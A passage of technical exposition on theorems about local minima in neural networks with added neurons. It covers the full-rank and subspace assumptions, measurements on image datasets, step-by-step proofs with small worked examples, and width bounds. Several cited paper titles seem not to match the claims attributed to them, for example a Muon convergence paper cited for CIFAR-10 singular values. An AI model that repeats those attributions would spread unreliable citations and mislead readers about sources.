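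Read literally, the condition fails for any digital images whose class subspace has at least two dimensions. Pixels take finitely many values, so only finitely many images are possible, and at least one must have positive probability.

The proof needs only two facts about the training set. Any r+ distinct positive examples must be linearly independent, and no positive example may lie in the negative class subspace. The same must hold with the classes exchanged. Exact duplicates with the same label don't affect the proof, since we can treat them as a single example with a larger weight in the loss. Large datasets do contain duplicates. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) found some within the training set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. If an image appears under both labels, zero training error is impossible, because no network can classify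 both copies correctly.

Checking every set of r+ examples is impractical for a large class, but some violations are quick to find. If a coordinate is non-zero in some positive examples and zero in at least r+ others, those others lie in a subspace of at most r+ − 1 dimensions, so any r+ of them are linearly dependent.

MNIST fails this check. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are blank in all 70,000 images, so no class can span more than 719 dimensions. Each digit has more than 5,400 training images, and the condition fails if a pixel near the edge is nonblank in a few of them and blank in at least 719 others. Such pixels can also inflate Δr with directions that are of little use. If a pixel is nonblank only in sevens, it counts as a direction that the ones lack, even though most sevens have no component in that direction.

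### One orthonormal basis for both classes

For their theorem, Liang and colleagues also assume that each class subspace is spanned by vectors from the same orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular unit vectors. This is stronger than requiring the classes to lie in different subspaces. For example, the line through (1, 0) and the line through (1, 1) are different subspaces, but they meet at 45 degrees, so no orthonormal basis contains a vector from each.

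The general test uses the principal angles between the two class subspaces. If the columns of B+ and B− are orthonormal bases of these subspaces, the min(r+, r−) singular values of B+ᵀB− are the cosines of the principal angles. *Commutativity preserving transformations on conjugacy classes of finite rank self-adjoint operators* (2019) states that two subspaces are spans of parts of one orthonormal basis exactly when the orthogonal projections onto them commute. The projections commute only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. *On Kahn's flow conjecture* (2026) shows that for each angle strictly in between, there is a plane that meets the two subspaces in two lines at that angle, and projections onto such lines do not commute.

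In the six-point example, the classes share the second coordinate direction and are otherwise perpendicular, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and the assumption holds.

Δr can also be found by counting the principal angles that are not zero. According to *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (2019), the number of zero angles equals the dimension of the intersection, and r is r+ + r− minus that dimension.

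A user who wants to cite the theorem as written has to check that all the angles are 0 or 90 degrees, but the conclusion also holds for tilted subspaces with the same r+, r− and Δr. Multiplying every input by an invertible matrix A and every weight vector by the inverse transpose of A leaves all the dot products w·x unchanged. The loss therefore stays the same, and local minima correspond to local minima. Ranks and linear independence do not change either. One can always choose A by extending a basis of the intersection to a basis of each class subspace and sending these vectors to different axes. The two subspaces then become spans of coordinate axes, which meet the angle condition.

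This is useful when the inputs include a constant coordinate, because adding that coordinate can make perpendicular inputs no longer perpendicular. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) meet at 60 degrees.

### Noise and curvature

Noise can raise the rank of each class, and no change of coordinates undoes this. If we draw 100 examples per class from the two planes of the six-point example and add independent noise of about one millionth to every coordinate, each class spans all four dimensions, so r+ = r− = r = 4 and Δr = 0. The extra singular values are around 10⁻⁵, far above the rounding threshold, so a rank routine counts them. The theorem no longer applies, although the data look the same. It still doesn't apply after reducing the dimension of all the inputs with a common PCA, because both classes then span the reduced space.

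A small sample can hide this problem because its ranks may simply equal the number of images. With 1,000 noisy images per class and 3,072 pixel values per image, the sample ranks are r+ = r− = 1,000 and r = 2,000, so Δr appears to be 1,000. But all 2,000 inputs are linearly independent and therefore linearly separable under any labeling. The separable theorem already covers them with one neuron, while the subspace theorem would require 2,000.

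The usual evidence for low-dimensional classes is weaker than the theorem requires. Liang and colleagues cite work in which a few principal components approximately reconstruct images of faces and handwritten digits. *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon* (2025) similarly reports that 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, have singular values much more concentrated than those of a Gaussian random matrix of the same size. But a matrix with concentrated singular values still has full rank if all of them are positive.

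Another common measure is the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. It can be far below the rank because the data may lie on a curved surface. For example, the points (t, t², t³, …, t^d) form a curve with intrinsic dimension 1, yet any d of them with distinct non-zero t are linearly independent. If two classes lay on two such curves, each would span the whole space, giving Δr = 0.

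### Measurements on images and network features

*Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2025) measures how close image classes come to lying in subspaces. For 5,000 images from each class, it counts how many of the largest singular values are needed to capture 99% of the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) quotes earlier estimates of the intrinsic dimension of whole datasets.

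| Dataset | Pixel values per image | Singular values for 99% of the norm, per class | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 115–155 | 7–13 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 40–80, except one class | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 60–120 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | varies | – | 26–43 |

A part with 99% of the norm leaves a remainder with √(1 − 0.99²), or about 14%, of the norm, not 1%, because the squared norms of the two parts add. Xu and colleagues therefore say only that these classes approximately lie in low-dimensional subspaces.

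Exact ranks are much higher. *Modularity Component Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis* (2015) found a rank of 644 for a subset of MNIST with the digits 1, 5 and 7, and 623 for one with 1, 7 and 9. Each figure pools three digits, so neither gives Δr for any pair. In photographs, sensor noise affects every pixel, so each class should reach full rank once it has more images than pixel values. CIFAR-10 meets this condition, with 5,000 training images per class and 3,072 values per image.

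Estimates of intrinsic dimension also vary widely with the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to 6,742 images of the digit 1 and got values from 7.9 to 84.7, although researchers generally expect 8 to 11. For 698 images of a sculpted face that vary in only three parameters, two for camera position and one for lighting, the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. Preprocessing also changes the estimates. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, normalizing the contrast of ImageNet's koala images raised one estimate from 24.9 to 72.2 and another from 45.0 to 70.0. These estimates are too unstable to use as r+ and r− in a formula for the number of neurons.

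A small classifier can take its inputs from a frozen, already trained network, and these features can come closer to the theorem's assumptions than raw pixels do. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, with an objective that pushes classes into separate subspaces. For CIFAR-10, each class's 128-dimensional features lie approximately in a 10-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. If this held exactly, two classes would have r+ = r− = 10, r = 20 and Δr = 10, and 2,000 examples would require 400 neurons.

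The CIFAR-10 features do not lie exactly in subspaces. Xu and colleagues passed data through a layer of random neurons and trained a linear classifier on the result. On synthetic data that lay exactly in subspaces, the classifier reached 100% accuracy once the layer was wide enough. On the CIFAR-10 features it stopped at about 99%, which they suspect is because the subspaces are imperfect.

Other features have almost the opposite geometry. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) fine-tuned a vision network on four tasks, covering high-quality faces, low-quality faces, whole people and objects. It describes the four groups' features as linearly separable, yet the largest principal angles between their subspaces are all below 0.001 radians (a right angle is about 1.57). For data like these, the separable theorem is the one to test, because the subspace theorem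 would depend on differences between the subspaces that are smaller than ordinary noise.

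## The proof for linearly separable classes

If the two classes are linearly separable, one hidden neuron is enough to rule out bad local minima. Theorem 2 of Liang and colleagues covers networks of the form

f(x) = a₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x) + g(x),

where g is a second network with its own weights, or simply zero. The theorem assumes that some vector u satisfies yᵢ(u·xᵢ) > 0 for every training example, that σ is twice differentiable with σ′(z) > 0 for all z, and that ℓ is a smooth hinge loss with at least three continuous derivatives. For any M ≥ 1, every local minimum then has zero training error.

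The proof varies the weights of a single neuron and holds everything else fixed. Let sᵢ = ℓ′(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)) be the slope of the loss on example i, and define

vⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢ yᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Examples that are correct by the margin have zero slope, so they contribute nothing to this sum. The proof shows that vⱼ = 0 at every local minimum, and then that vⱼ = 0 implies every slope is zero.

### Why vⱼ is zero at a local minimum

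**Step 1.** By the chain rule, the gradient of the training loss with respect to wⱼ is −(aⱼ/n)vⱼ. At a local minimum, this gradient is zero.

**Step 2.** If aⱼ ≠ 0, dividing by aⱼ gives vⱼ = 0.

**Step 3.** If aⱼ = 0, the gradient with respect to wⱼ is zero whatever vⱼ is, because the neuron contributes nothing to the output. Liang and colleagues' Lemma 1 handles this case with the Hessian in aⱼ and wⱼ. At aⱼ = 0 its entries are:

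- C/n for aⱼ with itself, where C = Σᵢ ℓ″(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)) σ(wⱼ·xᵢ)².
- −vⱼ/n for aⱼ with wⱼ.
- Zero for wⱼ with itself, since the output does not depend on wⱼ while aⱼ is zero.

Take the direction that changes aⱼ by α and wⱼ by vⱼ. The curvature of the loss in this direction is

(1/n)(α²C − 2α|vⱼ|²).

If vⱼ were not zero, this would be negative for small positive α, because α² shrinks faster than α. A local minimum has no direction of negative curvature, so vⱼ = 0. (The paper leaves out the factor 2, which does not affect the argument.)

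The lemma also has a shorter proof. While aⱼ = 0, small changes to wⱼ leave the loss unchanged, so the resulting points are also local minima. The derivative with respect to aⱼ must be zero at all of them, which means Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ) = 0 for every wⱼ in a small neighborhood. The slopes sᵢ are constant there, so differentiating this equation with respect to wⱼ gives vⱼ = 0.

This version of the proof needs only first derivatives of the loss and the neuron. The theorem therefore also holds for the squared hinge loss, max(z + 1, 0)², and the softsign neuron, z/(1 + |z|), although neither is smooth enough to meet the theorem's stated assumptions.

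### Why every slope is zero

**Step 4.** The inner product of vⱼ with the separating vector u is

0 = u·vⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢ · σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) · yᵢ(u·xᵢ).

In each term, the slope sᵢ is at least zero and the other two factors are positive. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so every sᵢ is zero. By the margin requirement on the loss, yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ z₀ > 0 for every example, so the training error is zero.

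Step 4 needs only one of the M neurons, and no step uses the offset a₀. Each of the other assumptions has a definite place:

| Assumption | Role in the proof | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The point is a local minimum, not just a critical point | Gives vⱼ = 0 when aⱼ = 0 | A critical point with aⱼ = 0 can misclassify examples |
| σ′ > 0 everywhere | Keeps the second factor positive in step 4 | Terms can cancel, as with quadratic neurons, or vanish, as with ReLUs |
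| ℓ′ ≥ 0 | Keeps the first factor non-negative | Under squared loss, examples that overshoot their targets can cancel the others |
| ℓ′ = 0 only beyond the margin | Turns a zero slope into a correct prediction | A zero slope no longer shows that the example is correct |
| Linear separability | Supplies u | Positive and negative examples can cancel in every direction |

Sigmoid neurons such as tanh and the logistic function meet the condition on σ. Liang and colleagues' summary table still lists "No" for the sigmoid class because they define the class by requiring σ(z) + σ(−z) to be constant, which also allows neurons with constant output. Leaky ReLUs need a separate argument because they have no derivative at zero.

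### The steps on three points

Take three examples in two dimensions, with u = (1, 0) as the separating vector:

| Example | Input x | Label y | y(u·x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | +1 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

Let g be a threshold neuron that outputs b if the first coordinate is at least t, and 0 otherwise. The loss is the fourth-power hinge, max(z + 1, 0)⁴.

The network a₀ + g(x) has a bad local minimum at a₀ = 0, b = 2 and t = 1.5. Its outputs there on the three examples are 2, 0 and 0, so it misclassifies example 3. The losses are 0, 1 and 1. Small changes to b and t do not affect these losses, and a small change to a₀ makes their sum (1 − a₀)⁴ + (1 + a₀)⁴, which is at least 2. The local minimum is bad because a₀ = −1, b = 2 and t = 0 would classify all three examples correctly.

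Now add one softplus neuron with a = 0 and w = (0, 0). The outputs stay the same, and the slopes are 0, 4 and 4. Since σ′(0) = ½,

v = 4·½·(1, 2) − 4·½·(−1, 1) = (4, 2).

The derivatives with respect to a₀, a and w are all zero, but u·v = 4, so by Lemma 1 the point is no longer a local minimum. Here C = 24(log 2)² ≈ 11.5 and |v|² = 20, so the curvature is negative for α between 0 and about 3.5. For example, moving to a = 0.1 and w = (0.4, 0.2) lowers the total loss from 2 to about 1.87.

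Steps 1 and 2 cover the case where a is not zero. With a = −1, w = (0, 0) and a₀ = log 2, the network has the same outputs and the same v, but the gradient with respect to w is (4/3, 2/3), so this point is not critical.

At a = 3, w = (1, 0) and a₀ = −3 log 2, with g unchanged, the outputs are about 6.3, 1.9 and −1.1. Every example is classified correctly with a margin greater than 1, so the slopes and the loss are zero. The point is therefore a local minimum of the kind the theorem allows.

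### Why any second network may be added

The second network, g, affects the proof only through the slopes sᵢ, which depend on the outputs f(xᵢ). Step 4 works for any non-negative slopes, and the derivatives of the output with respect to aⱼ and wⱼ are the same with or without g. So g can have any depth and width, and its neurons need not be differentiable, as the threshold neuron in the example shows.

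Training error is zero at any setting where no small change to aⱼ and wⱼ alone lowers the loss, so the weights of g do not have to be at a minimum. Such settings exist for every g, because when w₁ = u, a₀ = −a₁σ(0) and the other output weights are zero, a large enough a₁ moves every example past the margin.

However, g must not depend on the neuron's own weights. If g took σ(wⱼ·x) as an input, changing wⱼ would also change g, and the gradient would contain extra terms of either sign. The theorem therefore requires at least one neuron that connects the input directly to the output, so it does not cover an ordinary deep network in which the first hidden layer reaches the output only through later layers.

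### Gori and Tesi's earlier argument

Gori and Tesi (1992), in *On the problem of local minima in backpropagation*, had already proved a convergence result for linearly separable classes. Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing error signals backward through the layers. Gori and Tesi also gave an example in which backpropagation gets stuck even though some setting of the weights gives zero loss, so they looked for conditions under which this cannot happen.

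Their general theorem, as Nguyen and Hein restate it, concerns multilayer networks with squared loss. The neurons are bounded and have a continuous, positive derivative, with further conditions on how they level off at either end. A critical point is a global minimum if it satisfies two conditions:

- Every weight matrix after the first has full column rank.
- The gradient for the first layer's weights and offsets can be zero only if the error signal is zero at every first-layer neuron on every example.

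The second condition makes the error signals in the first layer zero. By the rank condition, if the error signals are zero in one layer, they are also zero in the next, so the error at the output is zero. The rank condition also means that no layer after the first hidden layer can be wider than the one before it, because a matrix can have full column rank only if it has at least as many rows as columns.

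Gori and Tesi themselves wrote of the second condition that "it is quite hard to understand its practical meaning". Nguyen and Hein explain that checking it requires the error signals at every critical point, and these signals depend on all the weights.

For separable classes, the sign argument from step 4 establishes the condition in a simple case. Take one hidden layer and one sigmoid output, with targets at the two ends of the output's range. The output cannot overshoot its target, so the error signal δᵢ at the output always has the opposite sign to yᵢ. At hidden neuron j the signal is δᵢ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ). The inner product of u with the gradient for wⱼ is therefore

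Σᵢ δᵢ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)(u·xᵢ),

where all terms have the same sign. The sum can be zero only if every term is zero.

With finite weights the output never reaches these targets, so δᵢ is never zero. Every critical point must therefore have all its output weights equal to zero, which the rank condition rules out. If the targets lie inside the output's range, an output can overshoot its target, which changes the sign of its error signal, and the terms can then cancel. A threshold-LMS error, which is zero beyond the target, prevents this. Networks with several outputs have a different problem, because each hidden neuron receives a sum of the outputs' error signals, which can have different signs.

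With a single output and one hidden layer, the rank condition requires only that the output weights are not all zero. Lemma 1 adds the case where they are all zero. Gradients alone are not enough to prove this case, because in the three-point example all the derivatives for the softplus neuron are zero at a = 0 while example 3 is still misclassified.

Nguyen and Hein's theorem for linearly independent inputs has the same exception. They note that the set of low-rank weight matrices has measure zero and conjecture that no suboptimal local minimum has such a matrix, but they could not prove it. Measure zero alone does not prove the conjecture, because a local minimum can be a single point.

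For a network with one hidden layer and a single linear output, Lemma 1 is enough to prove zero training error when the inputs are linearly independent. Its proof does not use the sign of ℓ′, so the lemma also holds for squared loss. The equation vⱼ = 0 then sets a weighted sum of these inputs to zero. Since the inputs are linearly independent, every weight in the sum must be zero, and therefore so must every error.

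Nguyen and Hein credit Gori and Tesi, and a 1997 paper by Frasconi, Gori and Tesi, with showing that almost all local minima are global for certain deep networks when the inputs are linearly independent. Gori, Frasconi and Sperduti, in *Learning Efficiently with Neural Networks*, extended the result for separable classes to recursive networks, which process a graph one node at a time, using the same weights for each node. Their result assumes that a hyperplane separates the label vectors of all nodes in positive graphs from those of all nodes in negative graphs. This condition is severe because a single node label that occurs in both classes violates it.

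Gori and colleagues also explain that gradients often vanish because the contributions of positive and negative examples cancel, and that separability prevents this by giving all contributions the same sign along u. They prove that it is also enough for one weight to receive contributions from only one class. The proof for classes in different subspaces similarly uses directions in which only one class has a component.

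### Whether a linear classifier would do

The theorem covers only data that a linear classifier can separate, and the perceptron rule finds such a classifier. Gori and Maggini (1996), in *Optimal convergence of on-line backpropagation*, prove that network training by backpropagation also converges to an optimal solution on linearly separable data when the weights are updated after each example. Even so, someone who only wants zero training error on this data has no reason to use a hidden layer.

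The theorem is more useful to someone who wants a network for another reason, such as better predictions on new inputs. Gori and Tesi report that multilayer networks generalized better than perceptrons in several experiments with separable classes. This evidence is empirical and dates from the early 1990s, but it is a reason to train a network even when a hyperplane would separate the classes. The second network g can bend the decision boundary in any way, and the theorem shows that this creates no local minima with misclassified training examples, as long as one increasing neuron connects the input to the output.

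The proof also applies to some data that is not linearly separable. It treats the inputs as fixed vectors, and these can be the features that the earlier layers of a deep network produce at a local minimum. If those features are linearly separable and feed into a last hidden layer of neurons with increasing activation functions, followed by a linear output, steps 1 to 4 show that the training error is zero. In such a network, a bad local minimum can therefore occur only where the earlier layers fail to make the classes linearly separable. Nguyen and Hein similarly argue that, when one layer is very wide, essentially every critical point at which that layer separates the training data is a global minimum.

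Lemma 1 strengthens this statement by moving the separability requirement back one layer, from the outputs of the last hidden layer to the features that enter it. If the outputs themselves were separable, the derivatives with respect to the output weights would be enough to show that every slope is zero.

If training changes the earlier layers, one can check separability only after training, when it is easier to measure the training error directly. If the earlier layers are frozen, the features do not change, and one can check separability with a linear program before training.

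## The proof for classes in different subspaces

For linearly separable classes, one vector u gives every term of a weighted sum the same sign. XOR has no such vector. Theorem 1 of Liang and colleagues instead uses directions in which one class has no component, and it replaces the signed products yᵢ(u·xᵢ) with the squares (u·xᵢ)². Squares are never negative, so the contributions of the other class cannot cancel. The squares enter the loss through the curvature of the neurons, which is why this theorem needs strictly convex neurons, while the theorem for separable classes needs increasing ones.

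The network is again f(x) = a₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x) + g(x), with any second network g. With probability one over the draw of the examples, every local minimum has zero training error if:

- The loss is a smooth hinge with p ≥ 6 continuous derivatives.
- σ is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, and σ″(z) > 0 for all z.
- The samples meet the full-rank condition, and Δr = r − max(r+, r−) is positive.
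- The number of neurons M is at least 2·max(n/Δr, r+, r−).

Liang and colleagues also assume that both class subspaces are spans of vectors from one orthonormal basis. A basis vector is positive-only if it belongs to the positive class subspace but not to the negative one. There are r − r− of these, which is at least Δr. Every negative example has a zero component along a positive-only vector, and by the full-rank condition every positive example has a non-zero component along it. Similarly, there are r − r+ negative-only vectors.

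Two neurons are enough to classify such data, and the others serve only to rule out bad local minima. If v is positive-only, σ(v·x) + σ(−v·x) equals 2σ(0) on every negative example and is larger on every positive one, because σ is strictly convex. A suitable offset a₀ then gives every output the right sign.

The proof has two cases, depending on whether some output weight aⱼ is zero. As before, sᵢ is the slope ℓ′(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)), which is zero exactly when example i is classified correctly by at least the margin.

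### Case 1: some output weight is zero

Suppose a₁ = 0 at a local minimum. Change a₁ to a small number η and w₁ to w₁ + εu, where u is any unit vector. The output on example i changes by ησ((w₁ + εu)·xᵢ), so the training loss changes by

−(η/n) Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ σ((w₁ + εu)·xᵢ), plus terms of order η².

Expanding σ in powers of ε splits this sum into parts:

- The part without ε is Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ σ(w₁·xᵢ). It is zero because the derivative of the loss with respect to a₁ is zero.
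- The part in ε is Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ σ′(w₁·xᵢ)(u·xᵢ). It is zero by Lemma 1.
- The part in ε² is ½ Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ σ″(w₁·xᵢ)(u·xᵢ)².

Liang and colleagues set |η| = ε^(9/4). The ε² part then changes the loss by an amount of order ε^(17/4), while the η² terms are of order ε^(9/2) and the next term in the expansion of σ is of order ε^(21/4). For small ε, the ε² part therefore determines whether the loss rises or falls. Since η can have either sign, a non-zero sum would let the loss fall, which is impossible at a local minimum. So for every direction u,

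Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ σ″(w₁·xᵢ)(u·xᵢ)² = 0.

Now let u be a positive-only vector v. The negative examples drop out, leaving

Σ sᵢ σ″(w₁·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ)² = 0, summed over the positive examples.

Here σ″ and (v·xᵢ)² are positive and sᵢ is not negative, so every positive example has zero slope. The slopes of the two classes have equal sums at any critical point, so the negative examples have zero slope too, and the training error is zero.

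XOR shows why the expansion has to go beyond second derivatives. With one softplus neuron, all weights zero, and the loss max(z + 1, 0)⁷, all four outputs are zero, so the network misclassifies both negative examples and the losses add up to 4. The gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so the usual second-order test does not show that the loss can fall. But for u = (1, 1), the sum in the case 1 equation is 14, not zero.

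| a | w | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 4 |
| 0.01 | (0, 0) | 4.004 |
| 0.01 | (0.1, 0.1) | 4.003 |
| 0.01 | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.989 |

The loss falls only when a is small compared with the squared length of w, which is why the exponent in η = ε^(9/4) is above 2. Any other exponent above 2 would also work.

The short proof of Lemma 1 makes the expansion unnecessary. It shows that Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ σ(w·xᵢ) = 0 for every w near w₁, and differentiating twice with respect to w gives the case 1 equation.

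### Case 2: every output weight is non-zero

At least half of the output weights have the same sign. Suppose that m = ⌈M/2⌉ of them are positive, and number the corresponding neurons 1 to m. If the shared sign is negative, the same argument works with the classes exchanged.

Move each of these m weight vectors wⱼ in its own direction uⱼ. The second derivative of the loss along this combined move, multiplied by n, is

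Q = −Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ Σⱼ aⱼ σ″(wⱼ·xᵢ)(uⱼ·xᵢ)² + Σᵢ ℓ″(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)) [Σⱼ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)(uⱼ·xᵢ)]².

At a local minimum, Q cannot be negative. The σ″ part of Q comes from the curvature of the neurons, and the ℓ″ part from that of the loss. If every uⱼ is a combination of positive-only vectors, the negative examples contribute nothing, and the σ″ part is at most zero because the aⱼ and σ″ are positive. The argument uses only neurons whose output weights share a sign, because with mixed signs the neuron terms could cancel.

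The loss part can still be positive, so the goal is to find directions that make the square bracket zero on every example. Each example gives one linear equation.

Let k = r − r−, and let e₁, …, eₖ be the positive-only vectors. Let P be the matrix with one column for each of the n examples and one row for each pair of a neuron j and a vector eₛ. Its entry in row (j, s) and column i is σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)(eₛ·xᵢ). (Liang and colleagues use only Δr of the vectors, which gives at least (M/2)Δr rows.) P has at least n rows by the width condition. Taking the inner product of the equation in Lemma 1 with each eₛ gives Pq = 0, where q is the vector with entries sᵢyᵢ.

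**If the rank is n**, then q = 0, every slope is zero and the proof is finished. This can happen only if the data contain no negative examples, because the column of every negative example is zero. The paper does not mention this, but it does not affect the proof, which also covers lower ranks.

**If the rank is below n.** The rows are then linearly dependent, so there are numbers βⱼₛ, not all zero, for which

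Σⱼ Σₛ βⱼₛ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)(eₛ·xᵢ) = 0 for every example i.

Set uⱼ = (1/aⱼ) Σₛ βⱼₛ eₛ. This makes the square bracket in Q zero on every example, so only the neuron part remains. That part is at most zero and Q is at least zero, so Q and each of its terms must be zero. Every positive example with uⱼ·xᵢ ≠ 0 for at least one j therefore has zero slope.

The remaining positive examples are those perpendicular to every uⱼ. At least one uⱼ is non-zero, and the vectors in the positive class subspace that are perpendicular to it form a smaller subspace of dimension r+ − 1. By the full-rank condition, any r+ positive examples are linearly independent, so fewer than r+ of them lie in this smaller subspace.

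A different choice of directions deals with the leftovers. Set uⱼ = αⱼe₁, with the numbers αⱼ chosen so that

Σⱼ αⱼ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) = 0 for every leftover example i.

This is a system of fewer than r+ equations in m unknowns. Since m ≥ r+, it has a solution in which the αⱼ are not all zero. The other positive examples have zero slope, and ℓ″ is also zero for them because they are correct by at least the margin. What remains of Q is

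−Σ sᵢ Σⱼ αⱼ² aⱼ σ″(wⱼ·xᵢ)(e₁·xᵢ)², summed over the leftover examples.

Every leftover example has e₁·xᵢ ≠ 0, so Q would be negative if any of them had a positive slope. All positive examples therefore have zero slope. The derivative with respect to a₀ again shows the same for the negative class, which completes the proof.

XOR also illustrates case 2. Here the network has two softplus neurons with output weights 1 and input weights (0, 0), and a₀ = −2 log 2. All outputs are again zero, the total loss is 4 and the gradient is zero. Moving one neuron's input weights to (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss to about 4.35, because the output rises on one positive example and falls on the other. If the other neuron's input weights also move, to (−0.1, −0.1), these changes in output cancel to first order. The curvature of softplus then raises the output slightly on both positive examples, so the total loss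 falls to about 3.86.

The proof needs less smoothness than the theorem assumes. With the shorter argument for case 1, it uses only two continuous derivatives of the loss and of σ, and σ need not be analytic. The cubic hinge max(z + 1, 0)³ is therefore smooth enough, though Liang and colleagues state the theorem only for p ≥ 6. *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives a later result that requires only a twice-differentiable loss and drops the subspace condition, but it adds a special neuron and a penalty on that neuron's output weight.

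### How many neurons the proof needs

For XOR, the bound is 2·max(4/1, 1, 1) = 8 softplus neurons.

In a larger case with 60,000 examples, r+ = r− = 300 and r = 500, so Δr = 200. Both 2n/Δr and 2r+ then equal 600, so 600 neurons are enough. If the two subspaces instead share 299 dimensions, then r = 301 and Δr = 1, and the requirement rises to 120,000 neurons, twice the number of examples.

The zero columns of P make a smaller bound possible, although Liang and colleagues do not state one. Negative examples impose no equations when the directions are positive-only, so it is enough for P to have as many rows as there are positive examples. If its positive columns are independent, the positive slopes are all zero, and otherwise its rows are dependent and the proof continues as before. Writing n+ and n− for the numbers of positive and negative examples, the condition becomes

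⌈M/2⌉ ≥ max(n+/(r − r−), n−/(r − r+), r+, r−).

The table compares this class-by-class count with the published bounds, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The bounds include the one for quadratic neurons from Proposition 1, which is proved below. The six points are the four-dimensional example from the section on checking the data.

| Data | n | r+ = r− | r | Theorem 1 | Class-by-class count | Quadratic neurons |
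|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Six points | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Large set, Δr = 200 | 60,000 | 300 | 500 | 600 | 599 | 501 |
| Large set, Δr = 1 | 60,000 | 300 | 301 | 120,000 | 59,999 | 302 |

Counting class by class roughly halves the number of neurons required when n/Δr is the largest term. It makes almost no difference in the third row, where r+ and r− already require 300 neurons of the same sign.

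The same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee for narrower networks. An example that is correct by the margin has ℓ′ = ℓ″ = 0, so only examples short of the margin contribute to the equations. If ⌈M/2⌉ is at least r+ and r−, then at every local minimum with non-zero training error, more than ⌈M/2⌉·Δr examples of one class are short of the margin. In the last row of the table, a network with 600 neurons could have such a minimum only if more than 300 examples of one class were short of the margin. Some or all of these examples might still be classified correctly.

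The networks in Theorem 1 are still overparameterized if one counts weights instead of neurons. Since r is at least 2Δr, a network with 2n/Δr neurons has at least 4n input weights, even if the inputs have only r coordinates. The class-by-class count lowers this minimum to about 2n. That is still more than the n weights that the derivative-matrix argument needs, but the subspace proof does not require a rank condition to hold at the point where training stops, so one can check whether its guarantee applies from the data and the width alone.

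### Quadratic neurons

With σ(z) = z², the required width does not depend on the number of examples. Proposition 1 of Liang and colleagues keeps the other conditions of Theorem 1 and requires only M > r. If the third row of the table had six million examples instead of 60,000, Theorem 1 would require 60,000 neurons, but 501 quadratic neurons would still be enough.

The proof can be written in terms of the matrix

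N = Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, for which uᵀNu = Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ(u·xᵢ)².

If u is positive-only, uᵀNu is a sum over only the positive examples. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all their slopes are zero. Likewise, if u is negative-only, uᵀNu cannot be positive, and it is zero only if the slopes of the negative examples are all zero. So it is enough to show that uᵀNu is never positive or that it is never negative. The slopes of one class are then all zero, and because the derivative with respect to a₀ is zero at a local minimum, so are the slopes of the other class.

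If some aⱼ is zero, the case 1 equation gives uᵀNu = 0 for every u, since σ″ is the constant 2. Now suppose that no aⱼ is zero:

1. The inputs span r dimensions and there are more than r weight vectors, so some numbers αⱼ, not all zero, satisfy (Σⱼ αⱼwⱼ)·xᵢ = 0 for every example.
2. Set uⱼ = (αⱼ/aⱼ)u, with the same u for every neuron. Since σ′(z) = 2z, the square bracket in Q, now summed over all M neurons, becomes 2(Σⱼ αⱼwⱼ·xᵢ)(u·xᵢ), which is zero.
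3. What remains is Q = −2S·uᵀNu, where S = Σⱼ αⱼ²/aⱼ. Since Q is never negative, uᵀNu is never positive if S > 0, and never negative if S < 0.
4. If S = 0, replace αⱼ/aⱼ with αⱼ/aⱼ + t·sgn(αⱼ) for a small number t. Then Q = −4t(Σⱼ|αⱼ|)·uᵀNu plus terms of order t². Since t can have either sign, uᵀNu must be zero for every u.

Quadratic neurons have the advantage in step 2 because their derivative is linear. One dependence among the weight vectors therefore removes the loss part of Q on all examples. For softplus neurons, each example adds a separate equation. The argument also works with output weights of mixed signs, because all the neuron terms contain the same matrix N.

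The conclusion also holds when M = r, although Proposition 1 does not include this case. If the components of the r weight vectors in the joint span are linearly dependent, steps 1 to 4 apply. If they are independent, they form a basis of that span. Lemma 1 for quadratic neurons gives Nwⱼ = 0, so N = 0 and all slopes are zero.

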